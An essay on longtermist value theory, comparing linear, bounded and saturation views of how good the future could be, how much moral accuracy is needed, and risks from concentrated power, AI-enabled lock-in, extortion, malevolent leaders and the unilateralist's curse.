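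Separate aggregation differs from both the lexical view and common sense. Suppose Omelas has a hundred billion happy citizens, like common-sense utopia, and the child's life is as bad as each of theirs is good. If f is applied to both goods and bads, the child lowers the city's value from 0.5 by only about 10⁻¹¹. But if there is such a city around each of 10²² stars, the children's total suffering is as great as the total happiness of a hundred billion cities, and the whole universe of cities is worth only about 10⁻¹¹. If bads are instead unbounded, that universe is far worse than extinction.

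Tomasik, in *Omelas and Space Colonization*, argues that people who think Omelas should not exist should reconsider their support for settling space, because Omelas is much better than almost any future we can expect. This is a strong argument against anyone who holds a lexical view, or a separate view with no limit on bads. It has much less force against someone who only thinks the citizens are doing something unforgivable. On a linear view that gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness, the children in those 10²² cities reduce the value of the universe by one part in ten billion.

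## Views on which broad decency is enough

Many people would reject both linear views and views on which a trace of bad is ruinous, because both imply serious flaws in societies that seem about as good as anyone could ask for. The easygoing liberal thinks that once people are free, safe and well off, a civilisation has achieved most of what matters.

He needn't think the world is close to this now. Moorhouse and MacAskill list moral outlooks on which the present is a catastrophe, from pro-life ethics to socialism, and he may agree with several of them. In a footnote, Forethought compares his position to that of someone with serious chronic pain who is otherwise satisfied with her life. Her life is going badly today, but a single cure would bring it close to ideal. Similarly, abundance could bring the world close to ideal by ending war, poverty and factory farming.

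The best case for the liberal's view is that nobody in common-sense utopia seems to have a complaint. A second inhabited galaxy would not benefit anyone who already exists, and the people who might have lived there do not exist to miss it. The hundred billion citizens disagree about whether pleasure, knowledge or worship makes life worth living, but each can live by her own answer. If ten billion of them have a false theory of wellbeing, the liberal sees little loss, because they still have the lives they want. Citizens only have to be decent, which means leaving others free and not harming them. They must also be right about who the others are, because a society that owned sentient digital minds could still seem free to all its voters.

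Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that futures like common-sense utopia seem nearly ideal because of a psychological treadmill. People think life would be almost perfect if only they had some particular thing, and once they have it they notice how much is still missing. If we got used to common-sense utopia, we might also come to see it as far from the best. This is a reason to distrust the first impression, but it doesn't show that the impression is false, because if people reset their expectations wherever they are, they would be just as restless in a future that really was near-best.

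### One balance with a low ceiling

The formal view that best supports the liberal puts a low bound on the difference humanity can make and uses joint aggregation, which subtracts bads from goods before applying the bound. With f(x) = x/(1 + x) and amounts in star systems, as before,

V = f(g − b)

so long as goods exceed bads. A net balance of one star system gives 0.5, and a net balance of nine gives 0.9.

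If everyone else's use of resources is neutral, the share of people with accurate moral views can be as small as the share that has to produce goods under separate aggregation, since one owner among billions could supply all nine star systems. If ordinary uses do even slightly more good than harm, their scale makes up the rest, and nobody needs accurate moral views.

The demand rises sharply if others produce bads. Let accurate agents hold a share p and let everyone else have value-efficiency e. The net balance is then 10²² × [p + (1 − p)e], which is positive only if

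p > −e / (1 − e)

when e is negative. If everyone else does as much harm as the best use would do good (e = −1), accurate agents need just over half of all resources. If the harm counts four times as much, they need just over 80%. A linear view requires more in the first case, 75% for a mostly-great future and 95% for a near-best one. But on a linear view each lost percentage point costs the same amount, whereas here a share slightly above the line secures nearly everything and a share slightly below it secures nothing. A hostile half can therefore defeat even this view.

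People who leave resources unused do no damage. If 1% of resources go to the best uses, 0.5% go to uses that are as bad as the best are good, and the rest lie unused, good uses still exceed bad ones by 5 × 10¹⁹ star systems. On these views, that makes the future practically as good as it could be.

### Tipping points and extinction

Moorhouse and MacAskill use "scale tipping" to describe the sudden change in a future's value when the balance of goods and bads is near zero. If a future has a million galaxies of goods and a million galaxies of bads that exactly cancel, its value is 0, the same as extinction. Adding common-sense utopia around one more star makes that future mostly great. They find it strange that so small a change could matter so much.

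Such an exact balance will almost certainly never occur, but joint aggregation also has odd implications in ordinary cases. A universe with 51% of its stars full of flourishing and 49% full of misery has a surplus of 2 × 10²⁰ flourishing star systems, so its value is almost exactly 1. No liberal should accept this. Joint aggregation supports the liberal's contentment with common-sense utopia, but not for his reason, which is that its people are free and unharmed. It lets him be just as content with a universe where nearly half of everyone is in torment.

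Another problem with joint aggregation is that it can favour extinction. If bads have no lower limit and the shares are reversed, so that misery has 51% of the stars, the future is worth −2 × 10²⁰. Even if the worst case is only −10,000, a chance of it greater than one in 10,001 outweighs an otherwise certain best feasible future. However, Forethought notes that our extinction wouldn't be an improvement if aliens would settle our part of the universe in our absence and would be more likely than us to fill it with bads.

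The defender could also limit how much bads can count in total, but then, as with separate aggregation, further misery would hardly count in a world already full of it. In such a world, it would be worth risking a vast increase in suffering for a small chance of enough goods to bring the balance back to zero. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this too.

### Which total has the ceiling?

The low bound applies to the difference humanity makes. It would seem more natural to put the bound on the value of the universe as a whole, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the view would then stop being easygoing. According to leading cosmological theories, the whole universe is far larger than the part we can observe, and may be infinite. It therefore very probably contains a great many alien civilisations. Suppose they already account for M star systems of net goods. If humanity adds x more, it raises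 the value of the universe by

f(M + x) − f(M) = x / [(1 + M)(1 + M + x)]

When M is much larger than x, the denominator barely changes with x, so the gain is almost exactly proportional to x. With M = 10³⁰, filling half of our 10²² stars adds half as much value as filling all of them, to within about one part in a hundred million, so accurate agents need the same large shares as on a linear view. If the universe were otherwise empty, M would be zero and the low ceiling would apply again. On this version, the number of people who must be right therefore depends on whether there are aliens whom nobody will ever meet.

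Bounding only the difference humanity makes avoids this dependence, but it leads to strange choices under uncertainty. In one example, there is a 50% chance that a distant civilisation flourishes around one star and a 50% chance that there are no aliens. Under Plan A, humanity flourishes around one star in either case. Under Plan B, humanity flourishes around three stars if there are no aliens and around none if there are.

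| | Aliens | No aliens | Average of f(humanity's difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: total star systems | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Plan B: total star systems | 1 | 3 | 0.375 |

Plan A ranks higher because it ensures that humanity makes a difference. Yet each plan gives a 50% chance of exactly one flourishing star system in the universe, and in the other half of cases Plan B gives three while Plan A gives two. Plan B therefore stochastically dominates Plan A, meaning it is at least as likely to reach any given level of total value and more likely to reach some levels. Forethought points out that a view that bounds the value of the difference humanity makes can still rank the dominated plan higher. Someone who cared only about how good the universe is would have no reason to prefer Plan A.

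*Better difference-making views* proposes fixing this by sorting each option's outcomes before comparing them, so that it no longer matters which outcome goes with which state of the world. Without humanity, the sorted totals are 0 and 1. Plan A's are 1 and 2, and Plan B's are 1 and 3. Plan A therefore adds one star system at each rank, while Plan B adds one at the first and two at the second, so Plan B is better. A drawback acknowledged in the post is that, on most such views, whether one option beats another can depend on whether a third is available. That is awkward, but less so than preferring a plan that is worse for the universe by every measure of its total value.

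### The charge of fanaticism

These objections would be decisive if linear views had no comparable problem. But linear views rank a tiny chance of filling the reachable universe above a guaranteed common-sense utopia, and many people find that ranking absurd even if nobody is obliged to take the gamble.

Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive features. *Reckless* theories imply that we should give up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain. *Timid* theories imply that we may pass up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. The rest imply that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

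Linear views are reckless when combined with expected value, while bounded views are timid. On the liberal's formal view, a civilisation that flourishes around a million stars already has a value of 0.999999, so it should refuse to fill all 10²² stars if doing so would add two in a million to the risk of extinction. Value rises so little beyond the first few stars that a tiny accurate share is enough, and no further gain is worth much risk.

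Bounded views also treat small and large stakes differently. With the same f, a 60% chance of 0.02 star systems is better than 0.01 for certain (0.0118 against 0.0099). But when both prizes are a thousand times larger, ten star systems for certain are better than a 60% chance of twenty (0.91 against 0.57). The *Summary* of Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* explains that anyone who rejects fanaticism must accept either reversals like this or something worse, which is a pair of nearly equal probabilities where no prize at the lower one, however large, is better than any prize at the higher one, however small. The reversal doesn't seem so terrible, since a person who already has ten flourishing star systems might reasonably be more cautious than one who has a hundredth of one.

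There may also be a middle view. According to the *Summary* of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney thinks sceptics about fanaticism should prefer "permissivism", the view that some gambles are neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as a sure thing. For a permissivist, common-sense utopia might have no exact value on the scale from extinction to a best feasible future. The question of how many people must be right would then have only a vague answer.

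### A ceiling for each kind of experience

Tarsney has also worked with MacAskill on the Saturation View, which puts the ceiling somewhere else. MacAskill set it out in a draft for Forethought in April 2026. On this view, value depends on how much wellbeing there is and how widely it is spread over different kinds of experience. He compares the possible kinds to a colour wheel with tiny lights above it. Each good experience adds current to the lights over its own kind and similar ones. The first few make the area much brighter, but the brightness has a limit, so the millionth near-copy adds very little. Bad experiences have a separate wheel.

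If we divide the wheel into separate regions and ignore overlap between them, the default version becomes

V = Σ cᵢ [φ(gᵢ) − φ(bᵢ)]

where gᵢ and bᵢ are the amounts of good and bad experience in region i, cᵢ is the most that the region can contribute, and φ is a function that levels off at 1. MacAskill's toy model has nine cells, φ(x) = x/(1 + x), and some overlap. Endless copies of one kind of bliss can light at most six cells there, while a varied world can approach nine.

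The Saturation View seems like good news for a civilisation whose members disagree. Ada wanted to fill the universe with the peace of meditation and Ben with the rapture of first love. On a linear view, at least one of them would be wasting resources. On the Saturation View, once there is plenty of both experiences, a universe with both is better than a universe with either alone. It would be a disaster, on this view, if everyone agreed on the single best experience and produced nothing else. MacAskill therefore suggests that variety could be a moral public good, since each person might sensibly choose the same best life for herself even though everyone who values variety would prefer different groups to live differently.

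But disagreement alone would achieve little of the possible value. MacAskill thinks a realistic wheel would have at least trillions of trillions of cells. If ten billion owners each fill their estate with their own favourite experience, they light ten billion cells and a few neighbours, about one part in 10¹⁴ of the wheel. To do better, people have to pursue variety within their own estates, including kinds of experience that none of them would choose. MacAskill concludes that if the view is right, eutopia is "a very narrow target". Even a future of joyful and diverse lives could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if those lives were all recognisably human, with none alien or artificial.

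He doesn't calculate how many people would have to aim at this target, or how many bads a near-best future could contain. The table is an inference from the simplified formula. It assumes that all regions count equally, that accurate agents spread their resources evenly over them, and that bads are spread evenly too. "Abundance" is the amount of good each region would receive if everyone spread all available resources this way, and an abundance of 1 gets a region halfway to its limit. The accurate shares assume that other people's resources do neither good nor harm, while the figures for bads assume that all other resources go to their best use.

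| Abundance | Accurate share, mostly great | Accurate share, near-best | Most bads, mostly great | Most bads, near-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | 90% | 25% | 5% |
| 1 | 33% | 82% | 23% | 4% |
| 100 | 1% | 8% | 1% | 0.1% |

When resources are scarce relative to the wheel, the view behaves like a linear one. When they are abundant, a small minority can light the whole wheel, but a small quantity of bads can also darken it. With a single region and 10²² stars, the view becomes separate aggregation for the whole universe, with its limit of one star system. Saturation by region therefore makes the view less sensitive to bads only to the extent that it also raises the accurate share.

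MacAskill's illustrative figures suggest that experiences would be scarce. He imagines it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of near-copies to get halfway to the limit for one kind of experience. With trillions of trillions of kinds, getting halfway for all of them would take about 10⁶⁰ experiences. A common-sense utopia around every reachable star would have only 10³³ people alive at a time, so it might stay near the top row even over a very long history, unless digital minds could pack in far more experience.

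The even spread of bads also matters. If all the suffering is of one kind, it can lower value in only one region, so a whole star system of identical torments barely reduces the total. MacAskill calls a related problem "cheap suffering": once there is enough suffering of some kind, one barely good life can outweigh an enormous amount more of it. He regards the difficulty with very bad worlds as the strongest argument against his view. He considers counting suffering linearly instead, but then value would have an upper limit and no lower one, and the suffering caused by a few cruel owners could again outweigh everything good.

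The view also faces the problem of aliens. A commenter objected that in a large enough universe, other civilisations would already have produced every kind of experience in abundance. MacAskill concedes in his draft that our universe may be like this. He suggests using infinitesimal numbers so that another good life still counts for something in an already full region. In regions that are very full but not infinitely full, small additions count in proportion to their size, and the view again resembles a linear one.

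### Who benefits from variety?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that the variety MacAskill values need not benefit anyone. Suppose a world where everyone lives the same excellent life is replaced with a world of varied lives that are each very slightly less good. Some people are worse off and nobody is better off, yet on the Saturation View the second world can be better. This violates the Pareto principle, which says that a change is for the worse if it harms some people and benefits none.

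MacAskill gives two replies. The first is that the value of variety lies in the pattern of the whole world, and that a strict Pareto principle would also rule out any value in nature, art or knowledge apart from their effects on wellbeing. This won't persuade someone who already thinks that only wellbeing matters. The second reply compares the universe to a single life. A person who chooses a long life of varied joys over endless repetition of her best moment makes some of her moments worse than they could have been, but that is no legitimate objection to her choice. If the boundaries between people are no deeper than the boundaries between moments, then it is also no legitimate objection to a varied universe that some lives in it are worse than they could have been.

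The comparison is attractive, but it overlooks that the person who chose a varied life gets to live it, while no one lives through the whole universe. The analogy therefore works only for those who already doubt that the separateness of persons matters. A reader of Forethought's newsletter similarly objected that, on this view, wellbeing is no longer good for the sake of the individual who experiences it.

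Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* defends variety on different grounds, arguing that it creates value through discovery, as people work out in their own lives what is worth caring about. It also argues that no planner can map every possible kind of experience and score them all. This view is closer to easygoing liberalism. If most of the value lies in people's own search, a free society secures it even if no one knows what the best future looks like. But if some experiences are much more valuable than others, a free search may still miss the best ones.

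### Improvement without a destination

Other critics accept that the target is narrow but doubt that anyone should steer towards it. In an online discussion with Moorhouse, one reader proposed replacing the voyage to an island with a ship that drifts through better and worse waters. The crew should improve the ship so that it reliably moves towards better waters. They would probably never reach the best place, but the essays are already pessimistic about reaching it, and a crew that aims only at the island may end up with nothing. The reader also cited the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the ideal.

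Moorhouse agreed that the island analogy is misleading in some ways, because how well things go on board also matters and there may be no sharp line between success and failure. He also agreed that it would be a mistake to do whatever makes a great future most likely, since that might mean handing all power to a few people and hoping they choose well. He defended aiming at great futures as a rule of thumb for increasing expected value, and added that the action with the highest expected value is not always the right one. He hopes that in practice the two approaches will lead to similar actions, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power.

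That hope is reasonable for now. People who disagree about the ideal can still agree that torture should stop, so steady improvement needs much less moral agreement than a near-best future does. But the proposal only changes what people should try to do. It doesn't reduce the accurate share that a fussy view requires or lower the 50% and 90% lines. On a linear view, a society could improve for a thousand years, become as good as common-sense utopia, and still have almost none of the value it could have had.

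### When we don't know which view is right

Nobody can be certain whether to be fussy or easygoing, so Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who divides her confidence equally between three utilitarian views. The first sets no limit on how good or how bad things can get. The second limits both. The third limits only how good things can get, and aggregates goods and bads jointly.

| | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
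|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The obvious method is to average each row. Common-sense utopia then has a value of (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53. The essay later equates this to a 54% chance of a best feasible future, but the correct figure is 53%. Either way, common-sense utopia is barely mostly great, so broad decency is barely enough.

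But averaging the rows assumes that the gap between extinction and a best feasible future matters equally on all three views. The views themselves don't imply this, because each determines only the ratios between its own differences in value. Multiplying a whole column by a million wouldn't change which choices are best on that view. Combining the columns therefore requires deciding how large a unit on one view is compared with a unit on another.

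One could instead equate the gap between the worst and best feasible futures across views. Moorhouse and MacAskill think any method based on such extremes is implausible, because the extremes depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe we can affect is over a billion times larger than people had thought. Under these methods, someone choosing between two projects of fixed size should then have given the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight. It would be very odd if discovering more galaxies made the view on which extra galaxies matter most practically irrelevant.

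They prefer two other methods. The first gives each view the same standard deviation of value across possible outcomes. The second compares the views in pairs. The unbounded view and the view with only an upper limit both count bads linearly, so they plausibly assign the same value to the worst future. The two bounded views plausibly assign the same value to the gap between extinction and the ceiling. To make the first pair match, we multiply the unbounded column by 10,000. A best feasible future is then worth 10,000 on the unbounded view and 1 on each of the others, and the combined value of common-sense utopia falls to about 0.0003 of that of the best feasible future.

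The choice of method can also reverse a decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe option with an ambitious one. The safe option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. In the arithmetic below, we treat eutopia and dystopia as the best and worst rows of their table.

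| What the views agree on | Common-sense utopia | Safe option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from extinction to best | 0.53 | 0.53 | −333 |
| Gap from worst to best | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

With the standard-deviation method, they find that the safe option comes out only slightly ahead of the other. They tentatively conclude that the unbounded view should usually count for more when all the options are better than extinction. If so, someone who is unsure between the views should mostly reason as if a fussy linear view were true, and should expect that a near-best future requires accurate agents to control about nine-tenths of all resources.

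A footnote in Forethought's edition gives a reason to doubt even that. It uses a thought experiment in which advocates of each view bargain over who gets the most influence in each possible world, before learning what the actual world is like. An advocate of the unbounded view would give up nearly all her influence in our world in exchange for influence in worlds where it is possible to create far more value, perhaps an infinite amount. The bounded views would then have almost all the influence in our world, and common-sense utopia would be worth close to 0.8.

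## Whether a few powerful actors can ruin the outcome

On a linear view, if everyone else achieves nothing of value, accurate agents need nine-tenths of all resources to make the future near-best. One owner of more than a tenth can then prevent a near-best future just by being wrong about what is valuable. A powerful actor can also do more damage than her share of resources would suggest, by making a choice that binds everyone else or by producing things that are bad in themselves. A society that guards well against one of these dangers may still be vulnerable to another.

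### Wasting a large share

On a linear view, an owner who holds a share s of all resources and uses it with value-efficiency e costs the future

loss = s × (1 − e)

Suppose three owners hold 60%, 30% and 10%, and anyone who is wrong achieves nothing (e = 0). If only the smallest owner is wrong, the future is worth 0.9 and is still near-best. If only the middle owner is wrong, it is worth 0.7, and if the smallest and middle owners are both wrong, it is worth 0.6. If only the largest owner is wrong, it is worth 0.4. Only the largest owner's error is enough by itself to take the future below the mostly-great line.

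This changes if mistaken uses have some value or do some harm. The largest owner can't take the future below the line alone if her mistaken use is at least a sixth as good as the best use of her resources. The middle owner can take it below the line alone if her mistaken use does more than two-thirds as much harm as the best use of her resources would do good. For the smallest owner, the harm would have to be more than four times the good that the best use of her resources would do.

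Usually nobody knows in advance who will be wrong. Suppose each owner has a 10% chance of being right, independently of the others, and achieves nothing otherwise. The expected value of the future is 10% of its maximum however resources are divided, because each unit has a 10% chance of belonging to an owner who is right. But the chance of reaching a given threshold depends heavily on how resources are divided.

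| Owners | Expected value | Chance of a mostly-great future | Chance of a near-best future | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Two, equal | 10% | 19% | 1% | 81% |
| Three, with 60%, 30% and 10% | 10% | 10% | 1% | 73% |
| Three, equal | 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 73% |
| A thousand, equal | 10% | practically nil | practically nil | practically nil |

Two equal owners have a better chance of a mostly-great future than one owner does, but only because half of the resources happens to be exactly enough. With three equal owners, at least two must be right for the future to be mostly great. With a thousand, about a hundred will be right, and the future's value will almost certainly be between 0.07 and 0.13.

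Whether concentrated ownership makes ruin more likely therefore depends on what counts as ruin. If ruin means losing everything, a single owner will probably suffer it and a thousand owners almost certainly won't. If it means falling short of half the value, a thousand owners are practically certain to suffer it, while a single owner has a 10% chance of avoiding it. The expected value is the same in both cases.

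Expected value is the best guide here because the scale is built from gambles and so already takes risk into account. Someone who accepts a linear view on this scale but still prefers the thousand owners because they are safer is counting her dislike of risk twice.

On an easygoing view, where value has a low ceiling, the division of resources does affect expected value. If each owner independently has a 10% chance of being accurate, and one accurate owner can supply nearly all the good that counts while the others merely waste their resources, the chance of success is 10% with one owner, 27% with three and almost 100% with a thousand. Leaving all the resources to one owner is therefore much riskier than dividing them among a thousand, even though such a view is easy to satisfy.

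### Choices that bind everyone

A brief early lead could be enough to secure a 60% share of the reachable universe. MacAskill estimates that the sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and every other reachable galaxy. The craft would carry AI systems and tiny robots that could build an industrial base on arrival.

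He also thinks it more likely than not that the first settlers could hold what they had claimed. An attacker would have to move resources across many light years, probably in full view, and would know only where the defenders' assets had been years earlier. The defenders could surround their star system with dust, which would cause violent explosions when it hit anything travelling near the speed of light, or they could threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. So under a "finders keepers" rule, whoever is most powerful when settlement begins could remain so indefinitely. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time, and an allocation based on principle might use the wrong principle.

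Someone who owns very little can have the same effect if she decides how everyone may use their resources. A committee that controls 1% of the world's wealth but writes permanent rules for the other 99% has an effective share of 100%. If it chooses wrongly, the loss is 1 − e for the whole universe.

Permanent rules have been impossible so far because rulers die, their successors want different things, and institutions change. MacAskill describes how advanced AI could overcome these obstacles. A dominant government could train an AI system to understand and enforce a constitution, give it control over the police and the army, store copies in many places, and periodically consult the original to check that its successors' goals hadn't changed. Rulers might also live indefinitely. If Stalin could have trained an AI to closely imitate him in the 1950s, copies of it could have filled the Politburo,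 the police and the army. A later dictator might not even need surveillance, because he could design a population that sincerely approved of him.

A regime doesn't need all of this at the start. If it is secure for ten years, it can use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a regime has a 10% chance of losing power in its first period, and the chance halves in each later period. Its chance of never losing power is then about 81%. If the risk stayed at 10%, the regime would have only a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, and would almost certainly fall eventually. In general, a regime can last forever if the sum of its risks over all future time is finite.

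MacAskill isn't certain that any of this will happen. He estimates that events this century will reduce the variance in the value of the long-term future by about a third, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover. So he expects most of that variance to remain after this century.

One remedy is to put an expiry date on important laws and institutions. MacAskill cites Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to James Madison that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill notes that this argument fails if the living never die. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, and negotiations for permanent ones started five years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United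 States to join. But each renewal gives everyone a reason to spend heavily on influencing the new terms, and an expiry date does little to stop someone from claiming the galaxies before the law expires.

### Would a dictator come to want the right things?

The hope that a dictator would end up with accurate views rests partly on the help he could get from advanced AI. Forethought suggests that it could let each person run billions of simulations of herself, each reflecting for millions of years from a different starting point. The dictator would also be extremely rich. People usually satisfy their selfish wants long before their altruistic ones, so even a dictator who cared only slightly about the good might spend nearly all his wealth on it once his selfish wants were met.

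Forethought accepts that nearly all resources would go to whichever of a person's wants is hardest to satisfy, but doubts that this want would be altruistic. Someone might want as many blissful copies of himself as possible, or to collect galaxies as others collect stamps, or to have more shrines to himself than his rival has. Very rich people today also don't seem to become overwhelmingly generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This hardly supports the optimistic prediction, though it is weak evidence about someone who owns everything, since even a billionaire has rivals to outspend.

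The dictator might also decline to act on the conclusions of his own reflection. Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong has some motivation not to do it. If they are right, a dictator who likes his life may prefer not to learn what morality requires. He could also learn it and not care, if externalists, who deny this link between belief and motivation, are right. His advisers could try to explain their reasoning, but he may not be persuaded in an afternoon by arguments he would accept after a million years. Forethought compares their task to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

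These doubts apply to nearly everyone, so they don't show that a dictator would do worse than other people. If the dictator were chosen at random, the expected value of the future on a linear view would be the same as if everyone received an equal share and nobody traded. The case against dictatorship in particular has to rest on other grounds, and MacAskill gives three. Dictators aren't chosen at random, and those who seize power are more likely than average to be cruel. Dictators can avoid opposing arguments entirely, while other people often have to justify their views to critics. And a world with one ruler loses the benefits of bargaining between people with different moral views.

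Someone who expects nobody else to converge on her values might conclude that she should seek power herself. Forethought replies with an example. Suppose she has a billionth of all power, and the future is on course to achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if she had all the power. Making herself a hundred times more powerful would raise that fraction to only a millionth. If many different beings would converge on the truth under good conditions, the future is worth far more, and she could plausibly do more good by slightly improving everyone's prospects. As Forethought admits in a footnote, this reply doesn't work for someone already close to absolute power, and those are the people whose ambitions matter most here.

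### Threats and extortion

An actor may also deliberately produce bads to pressure someone who cares about them. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer, and if he gives in, he has fewer resources for doing good. Either way, the world is worse by his standards than it would have been without her.

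Extortion can therefore reduce the value of the future even if nobody carries out a threat. Suppose people with accurate views begin with 60% of all resources and give half of their share to extortionists. On a linear view, with e = 0, the value of the future falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Forethought suspects that people with accurate views would be less willing to make threats themselves, in which case extortion would tend to move resources away from them.

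When someone carries out a threat, the damage depends on how heavily bads count relative to goods. If threats use up 1% of all resources in the worst possible way, and the rest goes to its best use, the future's value is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 on a linear view that weighs goods and bads equally. If bads count ten times as much as goods, the value is 0.89, just short of near-best. If they count a hundred times as much, it is −0.01, slightly worse than extinction.

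Forethought judges whether a mostly-great future is likely on each type of view, assuming that people with different values can bargain and that executed threats take up a small but meaningful fraction of resources. The last column of the table shows the results of applying the formulas for each view to the 1% example, again with all other resources going to their best use, and with the low ceiling on which common-sense utopia is worth one half.

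| View of value | Is a mostly-great future likely? | Value if 1% goes to executed threats |
|---|---|---|
| Low ceiling, joint aggregation, bads count like goods | Likely | almost 1 |
| Low ceiling, joint aggregation, bads count 100 times as much and have no limit | Unlikely | −10²⁰ |
| Low ceiling, separate aggregation, bads bounded like goods | Unlikely, and at most about zero value | about 0 |
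| Low ceiling, separate aggregation, bads unbounded | Unlikely, and probably worse than extinction | −10²⁰ |
| Linear, bads count like goods | Uncertain, and unlikely if views can't share resources | 0.98 |
| Linear, bads count 100 times as much | Unlikely | −0.01 |

Given the figure of 0.98, threats aren't the main problem on a linear view that weighs goods and bads equally. Forethought is uncertain about that case because the other 99% of resources probably won't go to their best use. Under separate aggregation, threats are the whole problem, because the allowance for bads is only about one star system in 10²², while 1% of the universe is 10²⁰ star systems. Forethought thinks that if people could prevent such threats, only linear views would still be an obstacle to a mostly-great future.

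Preventing value-destroying threats may be hard. Existing laws forbid blackmail and threats of violence, but not everything that could work as extortion. For example, Bob can legally ask Alice for money because he'll be sad without it, even if the thought of his sadness distresses her. Forethought doubts that everyone would agree to a legal system strict enough to stop all such threats, or that the system would be stable. It still recommends trying hard to prevent them, even if that requires considerable sacrifices.

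All of this is tentative. Forethought acknowledges that very little has been published on threats and that its own essay doesn't examine them closely. Researchers have a reason to stay quiet, because people who learn how such threats work may become more likely to make them. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of what share of the future's resources threats would consume, and in the table a share of 1% rather than zero is often enough to turn success into disaster.

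### Malevolent people in power

Threats are more likely if the people in power don't mind making them. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) discusses four traits that psychologists call the "dark tetrad": Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. The traits tend to occur together, and everyone has them to some degree. Althaus and Baumann are concerned with the few people in whom they are extreme, such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao.

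They think such people may be overrepresented among political, military and business leaders, because many of them crave power and some of their traits help them get it. They cite research linking these traits to threats of punishment at work. Their worst case is that a malevolent dictator with advanced technology rules forever and nobody is left to restrain him.

On a linear view, the harm such a ruler does depends mostly on how much of the universe he uses for cruelty. If he tortured a billion enemies and otherwise ruled well, the loss would be negligible as a proportion of what the universe could hold. On a lexical view, a single victim would make the future worse than extinction. But even on a linear view, a small chance of a ruler who fills the universe with suffering would matter. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, a 1% chance of that ruler cancels out a 10% chance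 of one who achieves the best feasible future.

Althaus and Baumann are cautious about the evidence. They call the link between malevolent leaders and many of the broader dangers "fairly weak", and note that historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm. Political instability and extreme ideologies may explain more than personality does. But some autocrats, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, adopted relatively beneficial policies, which suggests that a ruler's character matters.

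They mainly propose developing tests for these traits that people can't cheat, and using them to screen candidates for powerful positions. Most current tests are interviews or questionnaires, in which a clever candidate can lie. Doctors also tend to diagnose people who have committed crimes or can't control their impulses, and so miss those who are patient and charming enough to become head of state. Asking former colleagues might help. *Risks from malevolent actors*, by 80,000 Hours, rates the problem as possibly among the best to work on for the long-term future, but the organization knows of fewer promising opportunities there than in its top priorities. Screening also wouldn't stop a kind and sincere ruler with a false theory of value, who could waste as many galaxies as a selfish one.

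### When any one of many can act alone

Spreading power widely reduces the damage that one bad ruler can do, but it also increases the number of people who might do something drastic. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this is a problem even if everyone means well. Suppose N people each consider an action that would in fact be harmful, and each has an independent probability p of mistakenly thinking it good. If any of them can act alone, the probability that somebody does is

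P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If 100 people each have an independent 1% chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 63%. The most optimistic person decides for everyone, and the larger the group, the more she is likely to overestimate the benefits. Condorcet's jury theorem favours large groups, but it concerns the judgement of the majority, and here only the most optimistic judgement counts.

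One example from Bostrom and colleagues is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues also imagine twenty countries that can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead.

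The same reasoning applies when everyone has to cooperate and anyone can refuse. If a treaty against cruelty in space needs 100 signatures, and each party has a 1% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 63% chance that at least one refuses to sign.

The 63% chance that at least one of the 100 people errs matters only if one person's act affects the whole outcome. If each holds an equal share and can waste only that share, a 1% error rate means they lose 1% of the value on average. If any one of them could start a war that destroys civilisation, or release self-copying machines that fill the galaxies with miserable lives, there is only a 37% chance that nobody does.

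### Remedies and what they cost

To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". People who could act alone, or block others alone, should become less willing to do so, until the group is no longer biased towards drastic action or obstruction. They describe three ways to follow it.

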